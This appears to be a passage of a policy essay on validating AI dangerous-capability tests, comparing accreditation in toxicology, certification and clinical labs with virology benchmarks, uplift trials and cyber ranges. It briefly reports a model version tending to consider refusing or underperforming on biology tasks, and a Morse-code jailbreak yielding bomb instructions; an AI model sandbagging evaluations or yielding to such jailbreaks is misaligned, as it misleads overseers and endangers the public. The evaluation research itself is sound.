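Validating a new test against an older one can hide considerable error. Suppose a new cell-culture test agrees with the mouse test on 85% of chemicals, and the mouse test agrees with human experience on 85%. If the errors are independent, the new test agrees with human experience on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Depending on how the errors overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and comparing the two laboratory tests cannot narrow that range. An evaluator who validated a new virology test against an older question set would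 have a worse version of this problem if nobody had compared the older set with what beginners can do.

Toxicologists also divide the work differently than the argument for accreditation assumes. The OECD describes validation studies run by countries or by specialised institutions, some of them set up by law, such as the European centre that validates alternatives to animal testing. If a study succeeds, the method may become an OECD guideline for other laboratories to use. An individual laboratory then does not have to prove again that mouse lymph nodes provide evidence about human skin. So toxicology supports the claim that validation can include the link to the outcome, but it gives little reason to think that each testing laboratory should establish that link itself.

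The system is also unfinished. When experts met in Stockholm in 2002 to discuss a draft, many thought it did not properly cover the use of human data or the procedures for interpreting results, and participants at a later workshop could not agree on which kinds of test those procedures suit. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session description from a European toxicology society, describes a revision under way that draws on twenty years of experience. One aim is to set clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation, which AI evaluators could also benefit from.

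### Certification of people

Accreditation bodies can use the international standard ISO/IEC 17024 to assess bodies that certify people, such as crane operators or welding inspectors. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition in March. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), defines validity as "evidence that an assessment measures what it is intended to measure", with the qualification "as defined by the certification scheme". It defines reliability separately, in terms of whether scores are consistent across times, places, versions of the exam and examiners.

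This is largely construct validity. A certifying body wants to know about competence, which the draft defines as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. An examiner can only infer competence from what a candidate does during the exam. An accreditation assessor can therefore already ask whether an exam measures something its examiners cannot observe directly, so accreditation is not inherently limited to checking the accuracy of scores.

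The qualification about the certification scheme weakens this argument, because the certifying body may write the scheme, which states what competence a certificate covers and how to assess it. A body could define a crane operator's competence as knowledge of the rule book, and a written exam on the rule book would then be valid.

Other clauses limit this freedom. ISO/IEC (2025), an earlier draft from February of that year, requires a certifying body to involve subject experts in developing the scheme and to represent interested parties fairly, without letting any one interest predominate. Those parties can include employers, regulators and consumers. The body also has to do a job analysis, which identifies the job's tasks, the competence each task needs, and whether the exam covers it. A crane operator has to judge the wind and follow hand signals, so the analysis would show that an exam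 on the rule book misses those skills.

An evaluator could do the same with a few days of expert time. Suppose virologists list twenty tasks that a beginner must complete to grow a harmless virus, and find that the 107 text questions bear on only eight of them. Running the test a thousand times would give no information about the other twelve. The analysis would help the regulator interpret the 62% score more than another decimal place would. Biosecurity officials could approve the analysis along with the developer, which would make it harder to define the capability narrowly.

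Certifiers are also ahead of laboratories in dealing with cheating. ISO/IEC's February draft requires them to identify the risks of reusing exam materials, keep unauthorised aids out of the room and monitor results for signs of cheating. Whether a model's memorised answers count as a fault in an AI evaluation depends on which measurand the evaluator chose, but a candidate who bought the answers to an exam has not shown competence under any reasonable certification scheme.

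The draft is much weaker on outcomes. Its clauses on schemes and exams call for expert analysis and statistical records, but do not require anyone to compare exam results with how well people later do the job. The closest provision applies at recertification, when a certifying body considers, among other things, evidence of continuing satisfactory work. Even the requirement to reaffirm an exam's validity at intervals has left doubt about how to meet it. IAF (2021), the forum of accreditation bodies that then coordinated work in this field, had to run a survey to ask which methods were appropriate.

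A job analysis is useful for showing that an exam covers the right subjects, but it doesn't show that people who pass can do the work. Employers can accept this limitation because they supervise new staff and notice incompetence. With a dangerous capability test, evidence that the test was wrong would come after the harm.

### Clinical laboratories and the missing half of validity

American clinical laboratories use two terms that correspond closely to the narrow and broad readings of validation. *Analytical validity* is whether a test detects its target substance or gene variant. *Clinical validity* is how accurately a test identifies, measures or predicts a medical condition. A laboratory may detect a gene variant without error, but the result is useless to a patient if the variant is unrelated to disease.

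The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal programme that regulates these laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988. In its *Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs) Frequently Asked Questions* (2013), CMS states that CLIA "does not address the clinical validity of any test". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does address clinical validity when it reviews a test before sale, and CMS describes the two systems as complementary.

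FDA review and CLIA complement each other only where both apply. The FDA reviews tests that manufacturers sell to laboratories, but has generally not enforced its requirements for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For these tests, CLIA requires quality control, qualified staff and evidence of analytical validity, but a laboratory can meet these requirements without showing that the result means anything for the patient.

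Shuren and Hughes (2024), officials at the FDA and CMS, wrote in *FDA and CMS Statement* that the FDA knew of laboratory-developed tests that could have led to patients receiving too much or too little treatment for heart disease, and to cancer patients receiving inappropriate therapies. They also wrote that some tests had reached the market with unfounded claims. Their statement shows that a regulated laboratory can offer a test whose result misleads doctors, but it does not show how common such cases are, since it gives no error rates and argues for a rule the FDA wanted.

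Some private accreditors fill the gap. According to *Modernization of CLIA*, by the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine, a professional body, the College of American Pathologists and The Joint Commission both require laboratories to document clinical validity, and together they accredit more than 8,000 laboratories. New York State requires evidence for each registered laboratory-developed test that serves its residents. Laboratories can meet New York's requirement with published studies or clinical guidelines, so they do not necessarily have to run their own trials.

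This is the best evidence for the view that accreditation can cover the link between a result and its meaning. It also explains why laboratories can meet that burden. A laboratory that tests for a well-known gene variant can cite a large medical literature, but the virology evaluator would have very little to cite.

The FDA tried to make clinical validity a general requirement. In May 2024, it issued a rule applying its medical device requirements to tests made by laboratories, largely by adding a few words to its definition of a diagnostic product. A laboratory trade association sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, according to the FDA notice that carried out the judgment. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the agency had exceeded its authority, and that the FDA did not appeal. AABB had joined other health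 care organisations in opposing the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise care.

The old wording returned on 19 September 2025. CLP, a trade magazine, described this as a return to the FDA's earlier practice of choosing not to enforce its requirements for these tests. Whether any outside body checks the clinical validity of a laboratory's own test therefore depends largely on the laboratory's accreditor and on whether the laboratory serves New Yorkers. Patients told that a test came from a "certified laboratory" probably won't know to ask whether its clinical validity was checked.

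Before the court ruled, the government and ADLM, the laboratories' professional body, had disagreed about who could judge clinical validity. Shuren and Hughes said that expanding CLIA was "not the answer", because CMS lacks the expertise to ensure that tests work. ADLM wanted CLIA to require clinical validity and suggested that CMS could hire more staff or have third parties review the evidence. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since the FDA stood to gain authority and laboratories wanted to avoid a second regulator. But the concern about expertise also applies to AI, where an assessor who can check a scoring program may be unable to judge whether a trial with forty beginners was sound.

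### Known outcomes

The obvious objection is that these fields could validate the link because they had something to check it against. Toxicologists have chemicals that dermatologists already know cause allergies, and clinical laboratories can compare their results with biopsies or with what happens to patients years later. Nobody has a list of AI models that have and have not helped terrorists, and such a list could exist only if some models had already done so.

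| Field | Who names the use | Evidence linking the test to the outcome | What can later expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical safety tests | The test's sponsor, subject to regulators' acceptance | Reference chemicals; data from animals and people | Allergies among workers and consumers |
| Certification of people | The owner of the scheme, with interested parties | Job analysis by experts | Accidents and poor work |
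| American laboratory-developed tests | The laboratory, with review by some accreditors and New York State | Published studies and clinical guidelines | Patients' later health |
| Dangerous capability tests | Usually the developer or the evaluator | Trials on proxy tasks, where they exist | An attack |

The objection is partly overstated. Toxicologists calibrate tests for lethal chemicals using animals and records of accidental exposure, since they do not deliberately poison people. Certifiers mostly work from expert analysis, without measured outcomes. These fields differ from AI evaluation more in how much evidence they have and how often real outcomes reveal their errors than in the quality of each piece of evidence.

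That correction is important. A doctor who keeps seeing healthy patients with alarming results will eventually stop trusting the test. But if a developer wrongly concludes that its model gives novices no help with weapons, years may still pass without an attack, because attacks are rare for other reasons. The developer might take this as confirmation. Cyber attacks happen every day and often leave records, so evaluators of cyber capabilities have a better chance of learning that they were wrong.

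The number of reference cases also matters. A toxicologist can order fifty chemicals with quite different structures from a catalogue. But advanced models come from a handful of developers and learn from overlapping data, so ten of them may be closer to ten batches of the same few chemicals. The calculation that gave a requirement of 29 dangerous models assumed the models were independent, so the real requirement could be much larger.

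### Gathering comparable evidence

Evaluators could get comparable evidence the way toxicologists do, by running trials on a range of models once and then relying on a question set whose scores had predicted the trial results. Those who get only a few days with a new model would not have time for anything slower.

The trials would be large. If 5% of unaided beginners finish a task and 15% of those with a model do, an experimenter needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing ten models against one shared unaided group would take eleven groups, or about 1,540 people, each of whom might spend weeks in a supervised laboratory. A single evaluator could hardly pay for that, but governments might, as they do for the validation of chemical tests. This is another reason to think that the evidence would come from a joint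 programme and not from a laboratory's own file.

The programme would also have to choose its prediction rule before seeing the results used to test it. With ten models and dozens of possible question sets, some set would probably rank the models in the right order by luck. The programme could fix the rule after five models and test it on the other five.

Studies have already compared beginners working in laboratories with and without AI models, and others have compared tests on simulated computer networks with real intrusions. If high scores on the question sets and simulations correlate with real success, the third premise has some support. If they do not, the other two premises would still be true, but an honest evaluator would have no construct evidence to put in the file.

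### Whether construct validity belongs to measurement science

Another question is whether the people who would run such a scheme consider construct validity part of their job. NIST accredits laboratories and is the American metrology institute, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a list of open questions in AI measurement science. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman put construct validity near the top of that list. They write that claims about a system's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often do not match what the benchmark measures, such as accuracy at answering mathematics problems. They call assessing construct validity "a critical step in AI evaluation" and ask how evaluators can achieve it.

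Supporters of broad validation can point out that a national metrology institute has treated the subject as part of measurement science. Keller and colleagues even include uplift, asking whether AI can improve people's ability to do realistic biological laboratory research and what reproducible experiments could show it. They also write that a measurement's validity depends on the context of the evaluation and the claims it supports, which is close to saying that validation is relative to use.

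Critics can cite the same list as evidence that nobody yet knows how to do it. An assessor checks a laboratory's work against accepted practice, and the metrologists are still asking what good practice would be. This is a fair description of the present, but the list is weaker evidence than critics might hope, because it also includes the question of how to identify and report uncertainty, which testing laboratories have handled for decades in other fields. NIST's staff consider some questions open for AI because few people have applied existing methods to it, and others because no method exists, but the post does not separate the two. It is also a research blog post that invites comments, so it does not commit NIST's accreditation programme to anything.

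A broader group reached a similar position when more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) discusses weak construct validity under metrology for AI risk assessment. It lists this problem with weak internal validity, where results reflect quirks of the test, and weak external validity, where results do not carry over to real use. According to the paper, better metrology would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and more precise identification of the capability levels that should trigger action.

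Supporters can quote that passage, but critics can cite other parts of the same document. Song and colleagues elsewhere summarise the aim of metrology as making measurements "precise and repeatable", which is the narrow reading. They also give weak construct validity as an example of measurements lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, though a test can have all three and still measure the wrong thing. They discuss uplift studies separately, among field tests. However, the contributors had to combine many incompatible vocabularies and say that their definitions only specify their own usage, so the heading a topic appears under is weak evidence for either side.

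Five staff members of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's counterpart of NIST, helped to write *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work in a similar way. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues say that metrology provides the methods and definitions for evaluating all measurement results, including those for AI. They also think that a model's validity can depend on how well its makers define the real-world concepts behind it. But in their table of evaluation approaches, verification and validation cover questions such as whether a system classifies its output as the vendor claims, while programme evaluation, the study of real-world effects, covers whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work.

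Uplift is much closer to the question about people's work. If Schwartz and colleagues are right about the division of labour, a testing laboratory is the wrong place to establish uplift, and a regulator should commission that research separately. The laboratory could still cite the research in its validation file, as clinical laboratories cite published studies. The dispute is then mostly over who produces the evidence, and a scheme could work either way, as long as somebody produces it.

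Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release. Models have changed a great deal since 2025, but more capable models give evaluators more behaviours to search.

A supporter of accreditation can accept all of that. Validation for an intended use means little unless laboratories sometimes fail to show that their methods are fit for that use, and a refusal to accredit a test for ruling out novice uplift would be informative. But regulators might never learn of the refusal, because an accreditation schedule lists the tests an assessor has approved and leaves out the claims a laboratory tried and failed to support. An evaluator could withdraw the claim that its test can rule out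 novice uplift, keep a more modest one, and receive a certificate that shows no sign of the failed attempt.

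## Biology: benchmark scores compared with a laboratory trial

Biology is the best place to check whether evaluators can gather evidence that a test measures what it claims to, because researchers have studied beginners with and without AI models both in laboratory work and on written questions. Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so they allow a rough comparison between how much AI raises test scores and how much it helps in a laboratory.

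### From question sets to weapons work

Evaluators can collect evidence under conditions that resemble a real attack to varying degrees. Question sets are the cheapest kind of evidence and resemble an attack the least. They show what a model can do once an expert has put the problem into words, but not whether a beginner would have known to ask or could use the answer.

In a planning task, a model or a person designs a long piece of work and graders mark the design against a rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes two such tasks on obtaining a virus. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic does not believe the newer model is less able. It found that Mythos 5 tends to write shorter answers, which often skip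 small steps that the rubric rewards. That is construct-irrelevant variance, and it was enough to put Mythos 5 below the threshold. Even a plan with full marks may fail when somebody tries to carry it out.

A laboratory trial tests whether people can do the work with their own hands. It doesn't test whether they could obtain what the organisers provide, such as an equipped room and supplies, and it doesn't use dangerous organisms. Someone making a weapon would also have to obtain materials without attracting attention, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Nobody can run that as an experiment, so even the best available evidence will never fully answer the regulator's question.

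Hong and colleagues reviewed published studies with human participants for the trial described below. They found that most had tested written planning or information retrieval, and that the few with hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Götting and colleagues published it in April 2025. Each question comes with a set of statements, and the test-taker has to identify every true one. The human baseline is about 22%, the average score of virologists who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

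The scoring probably explains some of that low average. Questions in this format have between 4 and 10 statements, and misjudging one makes the whole answer wrong, so a fairly small difference in judgement can become a large difference in score. If a question has seven statements and mistakes on them are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). At 92% per statement, that rises to 56%.

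Models passed the experts early. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the leading reasoning model when the test came out did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. In June 2026 Anthropic gave these scores for its recent models on the version with images:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
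| Virologists (average) | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% |

Anthropic treats the virologists' average of 22.1% as the mark of notable capability. Every model in the table scores more than twice that, so the threshold no longer separates one model from another, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to any particular amount of help to a beginner. The ranking isn't very informative either. If Anthropic used all 279 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between the two Mythos models is too small to be meaningful. Yet Anthropic judged from its full set of chemical and biological evaluations that Mythos 5 was significantly more capable than Mythos Preview.

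The companion Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers subject matter closer to the threat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. But it is still a set of questions, and Beam's developers interpret it as a test of knowledge.

### A trial with 153 beginners

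In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested the regulator's question about novices. They randomly assigned 153 Boston-area adults, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved, to an AI group (77 people) or an internet group (76 people). About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory from late June to late August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

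Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block hazardous requests switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of its members later reported using them occasionally for help with the study, but excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

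Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose the supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks, all using harmless materials, were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

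In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The P value for the success rates was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P value was 0.025.

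The P value of 0.059 covers everyone the researchers assigned, with dropouts counted as failures, so it concerns the effect of giving access to people who may lose interest. The 0.025 covers only people who persisted, and a determined attacker is more like them. But the researchers randomised all 153 participants, and those who persisted in one group may differ from those in the other in ways that randomisation did not balance. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. If the tests were independent and the models gave no help, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of the four P values fell below 0.05.

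Hong and colleagues then measured partial progress by splitting the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had got that far.

Because so few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI access multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In a group where 10 in 100 unaided beginners would succeed, that means about 14 with AI, though anything from 7 to 26 is plausible. The model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, it estimates a multiplier of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because it was chosen after the results were in, but it uses far more of the data.

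### What 5.2% against 6.6% can rule out

The main result rests on nine successes, too few to show that AI does not help beginners. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. The observed success rate was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 320 people per group.

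Other forecasters were also wrong. Subject experts expected a success rate of 12%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 27%. Growing cells turned out to be easier than the researchers had expected, although mentors traditionally teach it in person, while the DNA and virus tasks were much harder. This is a problem for the certifiers' solution of asking experts which tasks matter and how hard they are. Experts can list the tasks, but here they overestimated how hard beginners would find some of them and underestimated others.

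The models are also out of date. Participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since better models, better interfaces and more practised users could all raise the uplift. The 5.2% also applies only to people with almost no training. Anthropic's testers, who were mostly scientists, found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. Trained biologists may therefore gain more than beginners, or less because they could already do the work, and Hong's trial cannot show which.

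Some of the uncertainty comes from how success was defined. On the second day, the researchers added an easier standard for the liquid-measuring task because few people were passing. After the trial ended, but before anyone knew which group the samples came from, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. Both decisions were reasonable, but they show that the share of beginners who can produce the virus depends on the pass mark, and that no one could set a sensible pass mark without seeing the work done.

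If the trial's statistical model is roughly right, its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models made a typical task five times as achievable for these beginners. People who expected an effect that large have reason to lower their estimates, at least for those models.

### The same generation of models on paper and at the bench

Zhang and colleagues had reached a much more dramatic result with written work. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written test questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did long design and coding tasks. The AI tools included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Hong's participants could also use all three.

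| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology design task (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

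With AI, the beginners scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than the virologists, who scored 22.2%. The long design task was the exception among the written tests. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific article, so nobody needed help finding it.

The study's headline figure is that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of 3.4. The apparent size of a gain also depends on whether it is measured in scores or in statements judged correctly. Under the seven-statement assumption, a score of 5.1% corresponds to judging about 65% of statements correctly, and 27.7% to judging about 83% correctly, so the same improvement is a factor of 5.4 in scores and 1.3 in statements. Both factors are correct, but the 5.4 is not directly comparable with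 Hong's 1.42 because nobody has established how the two scales relate.

Even so, I would not put the whole gap down to scales.

 

People doing laboratory work run into problems that question sets don't cover. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled with the DNA task, where the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong suppliers. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, and those requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the help it was getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

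The virology test gives a more precise result in less time, but it measures how well a model handles questions and statements, whereas Hong's trial measures whether beginners succeed. Mythos 5's 56% on the test has an expanded uncertainty of about 6 points, so its score is between 2.3 and 2.8 times the virologists' average, if that average is exact. An evaluator can obtain such a result within the few days that developers usually allow. Hong's trial took nearly 24,000 scheduled hours of participants' time, and its main ratio could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

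Evaluators cannot use Hong's trial to calibrate the test the way toxicologists check a new test against reference chemicals. Everyone in the AI group could switch freely between models, so the trial gives one pooled uplift for all of them, and a single value can't show how uplift changes with benchmark score. Participants who used the models more heavily also did no better at growing cells. A trial that assigned separate groups to a weaker and a stronger model would be more useful for calibration, though it would need still more people.

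### Uplift trials by developers

Developers also run their own trials, which are mostly smaller and use written tasks instead of laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, and only Anthropic had reported a trial by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

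Anthropic ran two biology trials for Mythos Preview in 2026. In one, participants wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that protocols written with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. This shows progress between the models but not how much either helps beyond what participants could do with the internet alone.

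For Mythos 5, Anthropic describes three exercises with people.

| Exercise | People with the model | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | None described | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with PhDs | Three chemists with the internet only | Moderate uplift, which Anthropic calls significant against the comparison group |
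| Defence against a crop disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None without the model | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

The chemistry exercise has the soundest design of the three because it has a group without the model, but it included only ten chemists. Even if all seven with the model had outscored all three without it, chance alone would produce that ranking once in 120 times. In the biology scenario, the participants estimated the uplift themselves.

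Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest sign that the model can stand in for rare expertise, because generalists did as well as people who had spent their careers on the disease. That conclusion depends on how the specialists would have compared with the generalists without AI, which is unknown because every team used it. Generalists took the top two places, but this would happen one time in five if all six teams were equally good. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams needed, but nobody timed an unaided team.

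Anthropic is fairly open about these limits. It could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work. It also expects models to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks, and finds that getting the best from them takes scientific expertise and skill with AI. The crop exercise used the final model, but the other two exercises used an earlier version without safeguards. On a small fraction of biology tasks, that version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

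Based on this evidence, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* rates the company's biology model "High" but below "Critical". Both developers were judging their models against thresholds they wrote themselves, and the trials were one of several inputs.

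### What a good trial would have to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes five common principles for such studies. Researchers should ask whether the outcome measures what they care about, whether AI access caused the difference, who the finding applies to, whether the statistics support the claim, and whether outsiders can check the work. Strength on one principle does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

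The most practical part is a template for claims, with entries for the population, the AI access, the size of the effect and its interval, the comparison, the period and the limits of the finding. Hong's main result fits it easily. Among beginners in the Boston area, the share who completed three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models than with the internet alone, with an uncertainty of roughly 8 points either way. Extending this result to newer models or trained people needs more evidence. Anthropic's crop exercise does not fit the template because it had no comparison.

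The guidance also calls for a fixed model version, but Hong and Zhang both added new models as companies released them. Adding models is closer to how people use AI, though it leaves the measured quantity less well defined.

Its statistical advice suits claims that a model has an effect better than claims that a model is safe. It recommends requiring a P value below 0.005 before anyone makes a new claim about the impact of AI. None of the P values that Hong and colleagues highlight is that low, and the chemistry exercise could not have produced one with a simple comparison of ranks. The strict cut-off protects against announcing effects that do not exist, but a regulator worried about weapons has more to fear from missing a real effect. A stricter cut-off makes that more likely unless the trial is larger. In the earlier example, each group would have to grow from about 320 people to about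 540. For a claim that a model is safe, the more useful number is the largest uplift that the data cannot exclude. For Hong and colleagues, that was about 2.6 times per task, and a developer would have to argue that an increase of that size is tolerable.

The guidance is new, and its writers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it makes studies better.

### Benchmarks as evidence of risk

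Hong and colleagues make the best case against reading biology benchmarks as measures of danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, but people use the scores to predict what novices can do. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may follow the wrong answer for a week. Much of the skill is also manual and visual, and people in the trial learned it better from videos.

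Zhang's results offer the best defence of the benchmarks. Critics had suspected that beginners would fail to get expert answers out of a model, but beginners with AI beat virologists on written tests. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, which suggests that people weren't using all the available help and will probably use more of it as they gain experience. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. On this view, a benchmark measures how much help is available, while a trial measures how much of it a particular group managed to use at one moment.

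Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing. But their tasks were all on a screen, and they describe the step to the laboratory as an urgent open question. Hong's trial is the better evidence on that point, and it found at most a modest benefit. However, Hong's participants had four hours of training, while some of Zhang's had experience testing language models. Hong and colleagues accept that the trial may therefore understate what a practised user could do.

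The evidence supports a fairly narrow use of the virology score. A high score shows that beginners could get expert-level written answers from a model, which is a good reason to examine the model more closely or add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic uses the score in roughly this way, as one indicator among several, and would class a model as strong as Mythos 5 in the riskier category unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The score does not support any numerical estimate of uplift. It also can no longer rule out concern about a recent model, because all recent models score well above the expert mark.

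Our virology evaluator could now enter Hong's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task in the validation file as evidence about beginners. An assessor would have to ask how long that evidence stays valid. The trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic alone published system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

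## Cyber attack tests: simulated networks compared with real intrusions

Unlike the virology evaluator, cyber security evaluators can compare a test with the event it represents. A model that gets through a practice network can attack a real one with much the same actions, and in 2026 models being tested did so. If evaluators can validate any dangerous capability test against real outcomes, they should be able to validate a cyber attack test.

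### From puzzles to simulated networks

The cheapest cyber tests are written questions on subjects such as cryptography and malware. They help developers track progress, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) they may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of these challenges at several difficulty levels. No model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

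Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute wanted something larger, a *cyber range*, because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or models can attack without harming anyone.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Another range, "Cooling Tower", concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. A third, "Zero Energy",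 is a company network with much stronger protection. AISI has reported these results:

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
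| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

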